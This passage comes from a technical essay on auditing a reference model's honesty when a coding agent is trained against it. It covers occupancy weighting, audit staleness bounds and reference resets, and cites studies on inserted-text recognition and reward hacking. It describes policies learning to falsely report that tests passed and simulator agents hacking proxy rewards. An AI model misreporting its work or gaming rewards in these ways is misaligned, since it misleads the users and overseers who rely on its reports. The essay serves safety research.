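For the preference experiment, Wang and colleagues generated 1,527 questions and kept those that a model answered consistently over seven paraphrases. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. The researchers placed text opposing each model's preferences in its reasoning, the beginning of its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether any of the text was not its own.

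Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. Across models, recognizing insertions and returning to the usual preference were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). An auditor therefore can't tell whether inserted text changed the reference's behaviour by asking whether it noticed any.

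In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, and they did so rarely.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less visible effect. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Five chat models from different developers read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and the others was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion.

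The effect depended on training. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, the pretrained model treated its own text and other models' text essentially the same. After supervised training, it treated them differently only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended this difference to other positions, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. A pretrained reference might therefore be more likely than a supervised one to treat the policy's text like its own.

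These effects could bias the score in either direction. A reference that disowns a false note may report the failure, which lowers q and raises the correction rate. Higher entropy could instead move q towards 50%, which would raise it for a reference that is usually honest. If foreign text flattened the choice between an honest and a false report as much as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 does, a q of 5% would rise to about 12%. G. and Lindsey did not measure honesty, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

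The effects may also be smaller in a real audit than in these studies, which mostly used text from unrelated models or text that opposed the model's preferences. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference writes text unlike the reference's own only after training has changed it.

In most evaluations, a model's ability to recognize that text is not its own is a source of error. Wang and colleagues warn that a developer may overestimate a model's alignment if the model refuses to continue bad behaviour only because it recognizes that the behaviour was not its own. An auditor of the reference model should leave this effect in, because the KL term also places the policy's text in the reference's own turn during training. If the reference recognizes a false statement there and corrects it, the policy receives a larger penalty for repeating the falsehood, so recognition is part of the q that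 the penalty depends on.

The auditor should remove only the cues that would be absent in training. Wang and colleagues replayed agent transcripts in which their evaluation software had inserted hidden tags into some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. Warning models that the text may be foreign also made them more likely to notice insertions and resist them. Rewriting the prefix in the reference model's own style would be a mistake, because the policy never produced the rewritten text.

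### The missing experiment

Developers already run tests similar to this audit. In a misalignment-continuation test, the model receives a transcript in which an assistant has started a seriously harmful course of action, and the evaluator checks whether the model continues it. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of the transcripts that Wang and colleagues used. They could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own misconduct, because it is hard to get a model to produce such transcripts itself. As examples of evaluations that use prefills, they cite those in the 2026 system cards (safety reports that accompany a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

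These tests examine the model a developer plans to release, on transcripts that evaluators chose. The distillation studies scored accuracy, and Cundy and Gleave scored a reference model's honesty only on prompts from their dataset. No published experiment appears to have scored a reference model's honesty on the states reached by a policy trained against it.

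## Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

A continuation test gives the reference a dishonesty rate in each state the auditor samples. To combine these rates into one figure, the auditor has to decide how much each state counts. The *occupancy-weighted score* counts each state as often as the policy visits it:

$$Q(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,q(s).$$

The KL penalty also weights states by how often the policy visits them, so a high score means the reference is dishonest in the states where the penalty most often applies.

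### One reference, two scores

In the running example, the policy changes both how often each state occurs and how the reference behaves in it. To isolate the first effect, suppose instead that the reference misreports in 1% of "tests passed" states, perhaps by exaggerating how many tests it ran, and in 30% of "tests failed" states, whichever model wrote the earlier part of the session.

| | Tests passed | Tests failed | Occupancy-weighted score |
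|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's dishonesty rate | 1% | 30% | |
| Share of reports in natural runs | 95% | 5% | 2.45% |
| Share of reports after training | 40% | 60% | 18.4% |

*(All figures invented or calculated from invented ones.)*

The score rises from 2.45% to 18.4%, although the reference has not changed at all.

### Sampling new states or reweighting old ones

The simplest way to estimate the score is to run the policy, sample states from its trajectories and average the reference's dishonesty rates there. A developer who has already audited the reference on natural prompts might prefer to reuse those results. *Importance weighting* does this by multiplying each old sample by

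$$w(s)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)},$$

where d₀ is the occupancy in the old audit. Here the weight is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, for a "tests passed" state and 0.60/0.05, or 12, for a "tests failed" state. The weighted average is again 18.4%.

The estimate is much less precise than the number of samples suggests. Of 1,000 old samples, only about 50 come from "tests failed" states, and those 50 now carry 60% of the weight. The effective sample size is

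$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_s\frac{(d_\pi(s)-d_0(s))^2}{d_0(s)}.$$

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence also measures how far apart two distributions are. In the example it is 6.37, so the 1,000 old samples are worth about 136 new ones. For this score they are worth only about 100, because the reference's reports vary most in the heavily weighted states.

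These weights also assume that the reference lies equally often in all "tests failed" states. In the running example it doesn't, so reweighting would give 2.5% instead of the true 10%.

An auditor could avoid that assumption by weighting complete histories. If the old audit used the reference's own sessions, the weight of a trajectory is the product of π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) over all its actions, because the probabilities of the tool outputs cancel. But a product of many ratios varies enormously. The average of the squared weights over the reference's trajectories equals the average weight over the policy's trajectories, and an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. Therefore

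$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[w(\tau)]}\le e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\|P_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

At a total KL divergence of 1 nat, 1,000 old trajectories give an effective sample size of at most 368. At 5 nats the maximum is 7, and at 10 nats it is less than one. A 500-token session reaches 10 nats at an average of 0.02 nats per token. The actual effective sample size can be much smaller than this upper bound. For the two kinds of state above, the KL divergence is 1.14 nats, which gives an upper bound of 318, but the effective sample size is 136.

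Reweighting can't measure the reference's dishonesty in kinds of states the old audit never sampled. Suppose the policy makes 20% of its reports in a kind of state that accounts for one in 10,000 natural reports. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 old samples include none of these states. The weights on the sampled states may all be moderate, in which case the effective sample size won't reveal the gap. The reference's dishonesty rate in the missing states could be anything from 0% to 100%. An auditor who reweights old results should therefore also check what share of the policy's reports come from kinds of states the old audit didn't sample.

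### Tokens, turns, trajectories or reports

The score also depends on what counts as one visit. Suppose each of the policy's sessions contains nine 50-token progress notes and a 450-token final report, ignoring the code in between. Reference A would lie in 2% of the notes and 20% of the reports, and reference B in 6% of the notes and 10% of the reports.

| Unit | Reference A | Reference B | Lower score |
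|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 11% | 8% | B |
| Turn | 3.8% | 6.4% | A |
| Trajectory with at least one lie | 33% | 48% | A |
| Final report | 20% | 10% | B |

*(All figures invented or calculated from invented ones. Each token counts at the rate of the statement it belongs to.)*

The trajectory row assumes that all sessions are alike. If B's false notes all came from the same 6% of sessions, where it lied in every note, only about 15% of its trajectories would contain a lie. B would then rank ahead of A by trajectory but still behind it by turn. And if the notes were as long as the reports, A would also rank ahead by token, while B would still rank ahead by final report.

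For the coding agent, the final report is probably the best unit because the user decides whether to merge the code after reading it. Counting every token would give a long report more weight than a short one with the same false claim. In a debate, a judge may rely on any turn, so the turn is a more natural unit. The trajectory rate is useful when a single lie anywhere in the trajectory would cause harm, but it does not measure how often the reference would lie if it ran the whole session.

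An auditor who picks the unit after seeing the results could make either reference look better.

### What the average hides

Suppose 1% of all the policy's reports, part of the 60% made in "tests failed" states, follow a failed test of a database migration that the user is about to run on live customer data. The reference lies in 90% of those states and in 29% of the other "tests failed" states, and its overall score is still 18.4%. A second reference never lies about migrations but lies in 31% of the other "tests failed" states. It scores slightly worse, at 18.7%, though most users would prefer it.

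A *harm-weighted score* corrects this by multiplying each state's term by h(s), the harm a lie would do in that state. If a false report about a migration does 100 times as much harm as any other, the first reference causes about 1,075 units of harm per 1,000 reports and the second about 187. The factor of 100 is a guess, and a different guess could change the ranking, so the auditor should publish the harm weights with the score.

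A state where q is near 1 matters even if a lie there is harmless, because the policy can lie there every time with almost no KL divergence from the reference model (0.1 nats when q is 90%), and training tends to make such states more common. *Per-stratum scores*, which give a separate rate for each kind of state, are the easiest way to notice them. They also let a developer recalculate the average when the mix of states changes, as long as the rate within each kind stays the same. The auditor needs to define the kinds in advance, because a search through many small groups will find some with high rates by chance.

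Dangerous states may not fit any group the auditor thought of. An upper quantile, such as the dishonesty rate that only 5% of visited states exceed, needs no groups, but it would miss the migration states, which are only 1% of the total. Sampling noise can also inflate upper quantiles. If q were exactly 20% in every state and the auditor sampled ten reports from each, about 12% of states would show four or more false reports, so the 90th percentile would appear to be 40% instead of 20%. More samples per state, or a statistical model of the noise, would reduce this error.

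### Penalizing a change in the states themselves

If a change in the mix of states makes an old audit misleading, a developer might try to keep the mix from changing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing such changes to address a broader problem, *reward hacking*. In the paper, the reward being optimized is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and it has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

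Their occupancy measure covers pairs of states and actions:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, so an audit of final reports should use undiscounted weights.

Write J(π, R) for the average true reward under this measure, R̃ for the proxy, and σ for each reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Their main theorem is

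$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})}\right).$$

If the proxy reward rises by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen too. The theorem requires that the policy never do anything the reference never does, because the correlation gives no information about the true reward where the reference has no data.

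The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to limit how much an average can change when the distribution changes. The same inequality applies to an honesty audit:

$$|Q(\pi)-Q(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|\le \mathrm{sd}_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where sd_ref(q) is the standard deviation of the dishonesty rate over the reference's own states, and χ² compares the two models' states. In the example with two kinds of state, the standard deviation is 6.3 points and √χ² is 2.52, which gives a limit of 16 points. That is exactly the rise from 2.45% to 18.4%, because with only two kinds of state the inequality becomes an equality. The χ² here is also the one that determines the effective sample size. A policy with a small χ² would therefore leave the old score roughly correct and the old samples reusable.

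Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in four realistic settings and a small gridworld. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, the policy learned to stop a car it controlled on a motorway slip road for good, which trapped the cars behind it but let traffic on the main road go faster. The pandemic simulator's proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose simulator's proxy rewards spending less on a diabetic patient's insulin. In the gridworld, a robot can stand where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty.

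| Setting | Reference | KL on actions | χ² on states | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on states and actions did better than the usual KL penalty in all four settings. In traffic, a penalty on states alone was clearly worse than the KL penalty, so controlling which states a policy visits does not always control what it does there. The fifth setting was a chatbot that answers single prompts. The policy cannot affect which prompt it gets, so penalizing states and actions together is equivalent to penalizing actions alone. χ² gave a slightly higher median reward than KL in this setting (16.94 against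 16.81, from a starting value of 16.37).

None of these experiments measured honesty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that choosing the best coefficient for the comparison required the true reward, which a developer would not have in practice.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem with how the method estimates occupancy. Nobody can calculate the ratio of two occupancies directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio, and with it the penalty, should in theory become huge in states the reference never visits, but Liu and colleagues observed policies that still visited such states because the original code trained the discriminator too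 little. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some. Their upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks, at best, with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many samples. An auditor who learned importance weights this way would have the same problem, because the weights would be least reliable in the states that the old audit covered worst.

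A second criticism is that the penalty may prevent useful learning as well as reward hacking. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. In one of them, diamonds are worth more than rocks, but a switch makes the observed reward for a rock ten times that for a diamond. For each gridworld, they compared a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and a desired policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any weight λ would make the penalized objective higher for the desired policy than for both of the others.

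In an invented example, the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the desired one and 30 for the hacking one, and the desired and hacking policies have divergences of 2 and 4 from the safe one. The desired policy beats the safe one only if the weight λ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 8, so no weight lets it beat both.

Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test in four gridworlds with two divergences and two ways of turning the trained networks into policies, using ten random seeds for each of the 16 combinations. In nine combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. These included all four combinations for the rocks and diamonds gridworld. Every seed had a suitable weight only in the gridworld with an absent supervisor, and only with one of the two kinds of policy.

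The test compared finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training with it might find a fourth policy that improves on the safe one without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues were also arguing for a rival method, which discards new experience if learning from it is likely to lower the return as the agent currently estimates it.

In tomato watering, Opryshko and colleagues found that a suitable weight existed in at most 30% of seeds, whereas the occupancy penalty had worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier experiment. The choice of reference may explain the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy trained on the true reward that took a random action 10% of the time, so it was already close to the desired behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained in a version of the gridworld without the misleading cell, and its skills transferred imperfectly. An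 occupancy penalty probably works best when the reference already visits most of the states that a good policy needs.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

The mix of states a policy visits can shift a lot even when the KL divergence at each step is small. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose actions stay close to the reference's, but it tends to give slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

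They also prove that no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The theorem covers a wide family of divergences, including KL and χ², and any increasing function of them. The proof uses a small environment in which an agent can leave a good state for a bad one but cannot return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the reference leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step and the policy with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in that state is only 0.004 nats, but the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states falls from about a half to about a third. If the discount factor approaches 1 and both leaving probabilities shrink in proportion to one minus the discount factor, the KL divergence approaches zero but the drop in the share remains.

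The coding agent could drift in the same way. Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of giving up debugging at each step, and the policy has a 2% chance. After 100 steps, the reference has given up in 63% of sessions and the policy in 87%, though the average KL divergence is less than 0.002 nats per step.

Small divergences do limit the change in states once we add them up over the session. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, proves a limit when the KL divergence is at most ε in every state. Pinsker's inequality implies that each step can then move at most √(ε/2) of the probability from some states to others. For the coding agent that is 4.4 points per step, which adds up to more than 100 points after 23 steps, so the limit allows any change. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the total KL divergence over the session, 0.17 nats, gives a tighter limit of 29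 points. The actual change is 23 points.

For text, the total KL divergence already includes the change in which states the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that KL penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as is true for a model that writes one token after another. They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. However, if a state is the complete history, the probabilities of the tool outputs cancel and the penalties still coincide. The penalties differ if a state is a summary that many histories share, such as "the tests have just failed".

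An auditor needs that summary as well as the KL total. The earlier shift from 5% to 60% of reports in "tests failed" states requires a total divergence of only 1.14 nats, which is easy to overlook when averaged over tokens. A count of the test results would show the shift immediately.

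## Repeating the audit as the policy changes

Training doesn't change the reference model's weights, so its dishonesty rate in any given state stays the same. An audit still goes out of date, because the states the policy visits keep changing. In the running example, the reference's score rose from 1% at the start of training, when the two models were identical, to 10% at the end.

Policy updates are the most obvious reason the visited states change, but anything that changes the probability of a trajectory can change them too. In self-play, where a model trains against a copy of itself, the opponent also learns and may start making accusations the policy has never had to answer. A developer may add harder tasks to the prompt mix, so that more sessions end with failed tests. A new version of the test runner may print results in a different format, which puts the reference in unfamiliar states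 even if the policy behaves as before.

### How far the score can move

Let P_old be the distribution of trajectories at the time of the audit and P_new the distribution now. For each trajectory, the reference has some probability of writing a dishonest final report. That probability lies between 0 and 1, and the audit score Q is its average. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It limits how far such an average can move, and Pinsker's inequality limits the distance itself:

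$$|Q_{\text{new}}-Q_{\text{old}}|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{old}})\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{new}}\,\|\,P_{\text{old}})}.$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the score can move by at most 10 points. A developer who can accept an error of that size would repeat the audit when the divergence reaches 0.02 nats, while one who can accept only 5 points would repeat it at 0.005.

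This KL divergence compares the current policy with the audited checkpoint, whereas the training penalty compares it with the reference model. A policy can start visiting entirely different states while its divergence from the reference stays constant, so the developer has to save the audited checkpoint and estimate the policy's divergence from it on trajectories from the current policy.

The limit applies to scores that average one number per session. An average over all turns gives long sessions more weight, so a change in session length could move that average by more than the limit.

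In self-play, the estimate must include the opponent's turns. These turns cancel in the KL penalty, but they don't cancel here because the opponent has changed since the audit. Suppose the policy's turns contribute 0.005 nats and the opponent's contribute 0.015. A developer who counted only the policy's turns would expect a change of at most 5 points, but the correct limit is 10.

A new kind of prompt makes the KL divergence infinite because the old mix gave it zero probability, but the total variation distance still limits how much the score can change. If 5% of prompts now come from a new kind of task, the score can move by at most 5 points. For a changed tool, the limit is the share of sessions in which its output differs from what the old version would have returned. If every session uses a test runner with a new output format, that share is 100%, and the developer needs a new audit.

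### Why the limit is conservative

The limit allows for the worst case, in which probability moves from states where the reference never lies to states where it always does. Raising the share of "tests failed" states from 50% to 60% takes at least 0.02 nats, which is the whole allowance. But if the reference lies in 20% of those states and never in the others, the score rises only from 10% to 12%.

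The KL divergence also counts every change in wording and every renamed variable, most of which don't affect honesty. A divergence of 0.02 nats over a 500-token session is only 0.00004 nats per token, and a training run could pass that within a few updates. At 2 nats, the limit is useless because it reaches 100 points.

A tighter bound uses the fact that the reference's report is either dishonest or not. By the data-processing inequality, the binary divergence kl(Q_new‖Q_old) cannot exceed the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions. At 0.02 nats, an audited score of 10% can rise to at most 16.5%, and a score of 1% to at most 3.6%, compared with 20% and 11% under the looser bound.

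The developer could also ignore wording and track only the kinds of state, such as whether the tests failed and whether a false progress note has not been corrected. This trigger would fire much less often, but it would miss a change in the reference's dishonesty rate within one kind of state, such as the rise from 5% to 20% in the running example. Only new continuation tests would reveal such a change.

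### Re-scoring old states and sampling new ones

*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation by researchers at Tencent, measured how training makes a model less likely to revisit its earlier states. A student with 0.6 billion parameters learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 48 mathematics questions. Before training, the researchers saved 384 of the student's responses and took the prefix before each of 32 positions in every response. After 40 optimization steps, 99.15% of the non-empty prefixes had become less likely under the student. The average KL divergence from student to teacher on the saved prefixes had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448 nats, so the student still differed from the teacher on prefixes it had become less likely to produce.

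The 99.15% figure sounds more dramatic than it is because it concerns exact wording, and the student may still write paraphrases. Some fall was also inevitable, because text sampled from one model has, on average, a lower log-probability under any other model. Response lengths are stronger evidence that the states changed. On the same questions, the initial student's responses averaged 759 tokens and the 40-step student's averaged 8,171, so an audit of the initial student's states would have included very few from late in a long response.

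The researchers also scored each version of the student on the prefixes of the others.

| Student being scored | On the initial student's prefixes | On the 20-step student's prefixes | On the 40-step student's prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.774 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| After 20 steps | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.523 |
| After 40 steps | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.427 |

*(KL divergence from student to teacher in nats, from* Teaching a Moving Student*.)*

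Between steps 20 and 40, the student's divergence on its own current prefixes fell from 0.505 to 0.427, a drop of 0.078 nats. Re-scoring the 20-step prefixes would have given a drop of 0.096, because it would have missed the student's move to states where it agreed with the teacher slightly less. In the first 20 steps, the move to new states lowered the divergence, accounting for 0.043 of a total drop of 0.269.

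An auditor learns little by retesting a frozen reference on old states. Apart from sampling noise, the reference would give the same answers as before, so any change in its score must come from new states. Old states are still useful for testing the policy. If the policy now lies more often when it starts from the same states, its behaviour has changed, not just the states it visits.

Some training methods deliberately reuse old states. In *Teaching a Moving Student*, when the student could write up to 32,000 tokens, training for 20 more steps gave an average accuracy of 29.37% on the initial student's saved responses and 26.52% on fresh responses. If a KL-regularized run reused old trajectories, the auditor would have to weight states by how often training used them, because the current policy might rarely visit the old ones.

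### When to audit

Suppose the coding agent trains for 1,000 steps. The reference's score on the policy's states starts at 1%, rises to 24% around step 300, while the policy is attempting large rewrites that break the build, and settles at 10% from step 500. (These numbers are invented.)

An audit at the start finds 1% and doesn't cover the states the policy reaches later. An audit of the final checkpoint finds 10%, which is the right figure for judging how well the reference anchors the finished policy. But it misses the states around step 300, where the penalty for lying was weakest. The policy may have learned to claim success in those states and kept the habit after it stopped breaking the build. A developer with only the final audit would struggle to explain where the habit came from.

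Auditing at fixed intervals is simple and stops anyone from choosing a favourable moment, but in this run an audit every 500 steps would find 1%, 10% and 10%. A KL trigger concentrates audits when the policy is changing fastest. However, the strict version fires almost constantly, and the version based on kinds of state can miss a change within one kind.

A small continuous sample avoids both problems. Training already produces new trajectories at every step, and the auditor could take five of them at random and have the reference write the report. Over 100 steps that gives 500 prefixes, enough to measure a rate of 24% with a standard error of about 2 points. The sample would detect the peak at step 300. If a kind of state makes up only 1% of reports, about five prefixes would come from it, too few to estimate the rate there well.

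The sample should continue even when the trigger doesn't fire. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the same problem in product development. A team may release changes that do well on an automated evaluation and run live experiments only on the doubtful ones. The team then no longer sees how the released changes perform, and if the evaluation stops predicting real outcomes, the remaining experiments can look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the team would otherwise have released without one. A trigger based on kinds of state needs the same check, because otherwise nobody measures the reference's honesty until the trigger fires.

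For most runs, the best plan is probably to audit a small random sample throughout, run a full audit whenever the sample or the trigger shows a change, and run another full audit on the final checkpoint. If the auditor saves the sampled prefixes with snapshots of their tools, they can return to step 300 later and test its states more thoroughly.

### When training replaces the reference

Everything so far assumes that the reference stays fixed, but several current methods change it during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because otherwise the KL term eventually dominates the loss and the policy stops improving. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*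 (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model is learning to reason almost entirely in a new language. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the reference is a moving average of the policy, so it changes continuously.

There are good reasons to reset the reference repeatedly during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Ordinary policy-gradient training with a fixed reference can still need exponentially many steps to get close to the optimum, because the best response first becomes extremely rare even as the average reward rises. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also keep the policy far from the optimum. With repeated resets, the penalty can be strong in every round and the policy still gets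 close to the optimum.

This guarantee is about reward, so if the reward favours a lie, the policy reaches an optimum where it lies. Each reset sets the reference's dishonesty rate q equal to the policy's rate p in every state. The coding agent lies in 30% of its "tests failed" states, so after a reset the reference does too, and the KL divergence between them is zero. From then on, the penalty discourages the policy from lying less often as well as more often.

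*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that if each of K rounds reaches its optimum and its result becomes the next reference, the rounds give the same final policy as a single round against the first reference with a coefficient of β/K. Each round multiplies the odds of lying by e^(Δ/β). The table starts from a reference that lies 1% of the time, with a weak incentive of Δ/β = 1.

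| Round | Policy's dishonesty rate at the optimum | KL from the current reference | KL from the first reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 nats | 2.09 nats |

*(Calculated from invented values. The KL columns cover only the choice between lying and telling the truth.)*

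A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would see five small steps. With a fixed reference and the same β, the optimal policy would have stayed at 2.7%. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), training with a fixed reference optimizes the penalized reward, but training with a reference that moves every round optimizes the reward alone.

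Resets strengthen honesty in the same way if honest reports receive more reward. They can also reduce some kinds of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets during training from human feedback led policies to regions where the reward model was more accurate. The coding agent would not benefit from this, because its evaluator rewards every false claim of success.

A reset requires a new audit, since the old one measured a different model. The staleness limit doesn't help, because the reference's rate may have changed in every state. At the moment of the reset, the policy and the new reference are the same model, so an ordinary honesty test of the policy on its own states also audits the reference. In the running example the result would be 15%, compared with 10% for the old reference. A developer could refuse to reset to any checkpoint whose rate is above a fixed ceiling,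 or reset the reference for code edits and keep the original one for reports.

When the reference is a moving average, there is no single moment to run this test. The staleness limit can still work if the KL divergence inside the square root includes a second term, the average divergence between the old and new references' reports in the policy's current states.

Repairing a reference has the same consequence as replacing it. After a bad audit, a developer might train the reference on the policy's prefixes, as Zhang and colleagues did to improve their teachers' accuracy. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026) repaired a related fault, the tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests. The model answered questions that contained the suggestion, and a frozen copy of the model scored each answer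 after reading the question without the suggestion. The rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning on answers the copy had written in advance reduced the rate only to 11.2% and also caused some large losses of ability, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. For the coding agent, the frozen copy could read the session without the policy's false progress note.

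The auditor would have to test the repaired model on prefixes that the repair did not use. Its rates may have risen in some states and fallen in others, including states where the old reference was honest. The new penalty will also push the policy towards different states, so even this audit will go out of date as training continues.

### Repeated looks at a moving score

Repeating an audit makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. If each of 20 independent audits reports a 95% confidence interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true score. The problem is worse if a developer keeps testing and stops at the first good result.

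*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) studies a similar decision about whether an updated model can safely replace the current one. Its method relies on confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. In 4,290 audits that replayed data through pairs of real models, the intervals excluded the true difference between the models only once.

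That result depends on the target staying fixed. The intervals had a nominal miss rate of 5%, but they missed the running average in 6.4% of audits when Balachandran made the mix of inputs drift smoothly, and in 15.9% when it changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the intervals every 2,000 inputs, so that each window estimated only its own average, reduced the misses to 0.01% of windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of restarting, because each audit had 20 windows and could fail in any of them.

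An honesty audit that pools its samples over a whole training run can obscure a recent change in the reference's score. Suppose the score is 1% for the first 900 steps and 10% for the last 100. With equal samples from every step, the pooled score is 1.9%. Taking more samples per step would narrow the interval around 1.9%, but that figure, though correct for the run as a whole, would still be far too low for the current policy. An average over the last 100 steps would be noisier but would give about 10%.

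Balachandran divides one error budget among a series of separate audits. If the total is 5% and each share is inversely proportional to the square of the audit's number, the first audit gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares add up to 5% even if the series never ends, and the work each audit requires grows only with the logarithm of one over its share. The proofs do not cover free text scored by a judge or models trained on preferences, and the largest language models in the experiments had 1.4 billion parameters and did classification. The coding agent's reports are a borderline case, because the audit needs a judge only to interpret each claim.

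Dividing the budget makes false certificates unlikely, but contrary to Balachandran's argument, it does not prevent honesty from declining gradually over a series of approvals that each allow a small decline. Suppose a developer resets the reference 15 times, and each time correctly certifies that the new reference's dishonesty rate is less than one point above the last one's. The rate could still have risen by almost 15 points. To prevent this, the developer has to compare every new reference with the original one or with a fixed ceiling.

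## What on-policy auditing costs

Each audit of the reference requires the policy to complete whole sessions, the auditor to restore the files and tools at each cut, the reference to write its continuations, a judge model to read them, and people to label some of them to check the judge. For a coding agent, the sessions usually cost the most because each can take many steps and several test runs, while the reference may write only a report.

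The budget in this section uses invented prices: $2.00 for a policy session, $0.01 to restore a saved state and have the reference read it, $0.03 for the reference's report, $0.01 for a judge call and $2.00 for a human label. Real prices depend heavily on the model and the length of a session. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $0.01 for a judge call and $0.20 for a human review. Comparing a coding report with a test log would probably take a reviewer more time than $0.20 would pay for.

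### Reusing training rollouts

Reinforcement learning already produces thousands of policy sessions, or rollouts, which an auditor can reuse instead of generating new ones. The reference model still has to write its continuations, and someone has to score them. The auditor can restore the tools only if the training system saved snapshots before deleting its sandboxes.

Developers may use a higher sampling temperature in training than in deployment so that the policy explores more. Rollouts reused from that training are suitable for judging how the penalty acts during training, but they may contain too many unusual states to represent the deployed agent. A few hundred fresh sessions at the deployment settings would show how much the difference matters.

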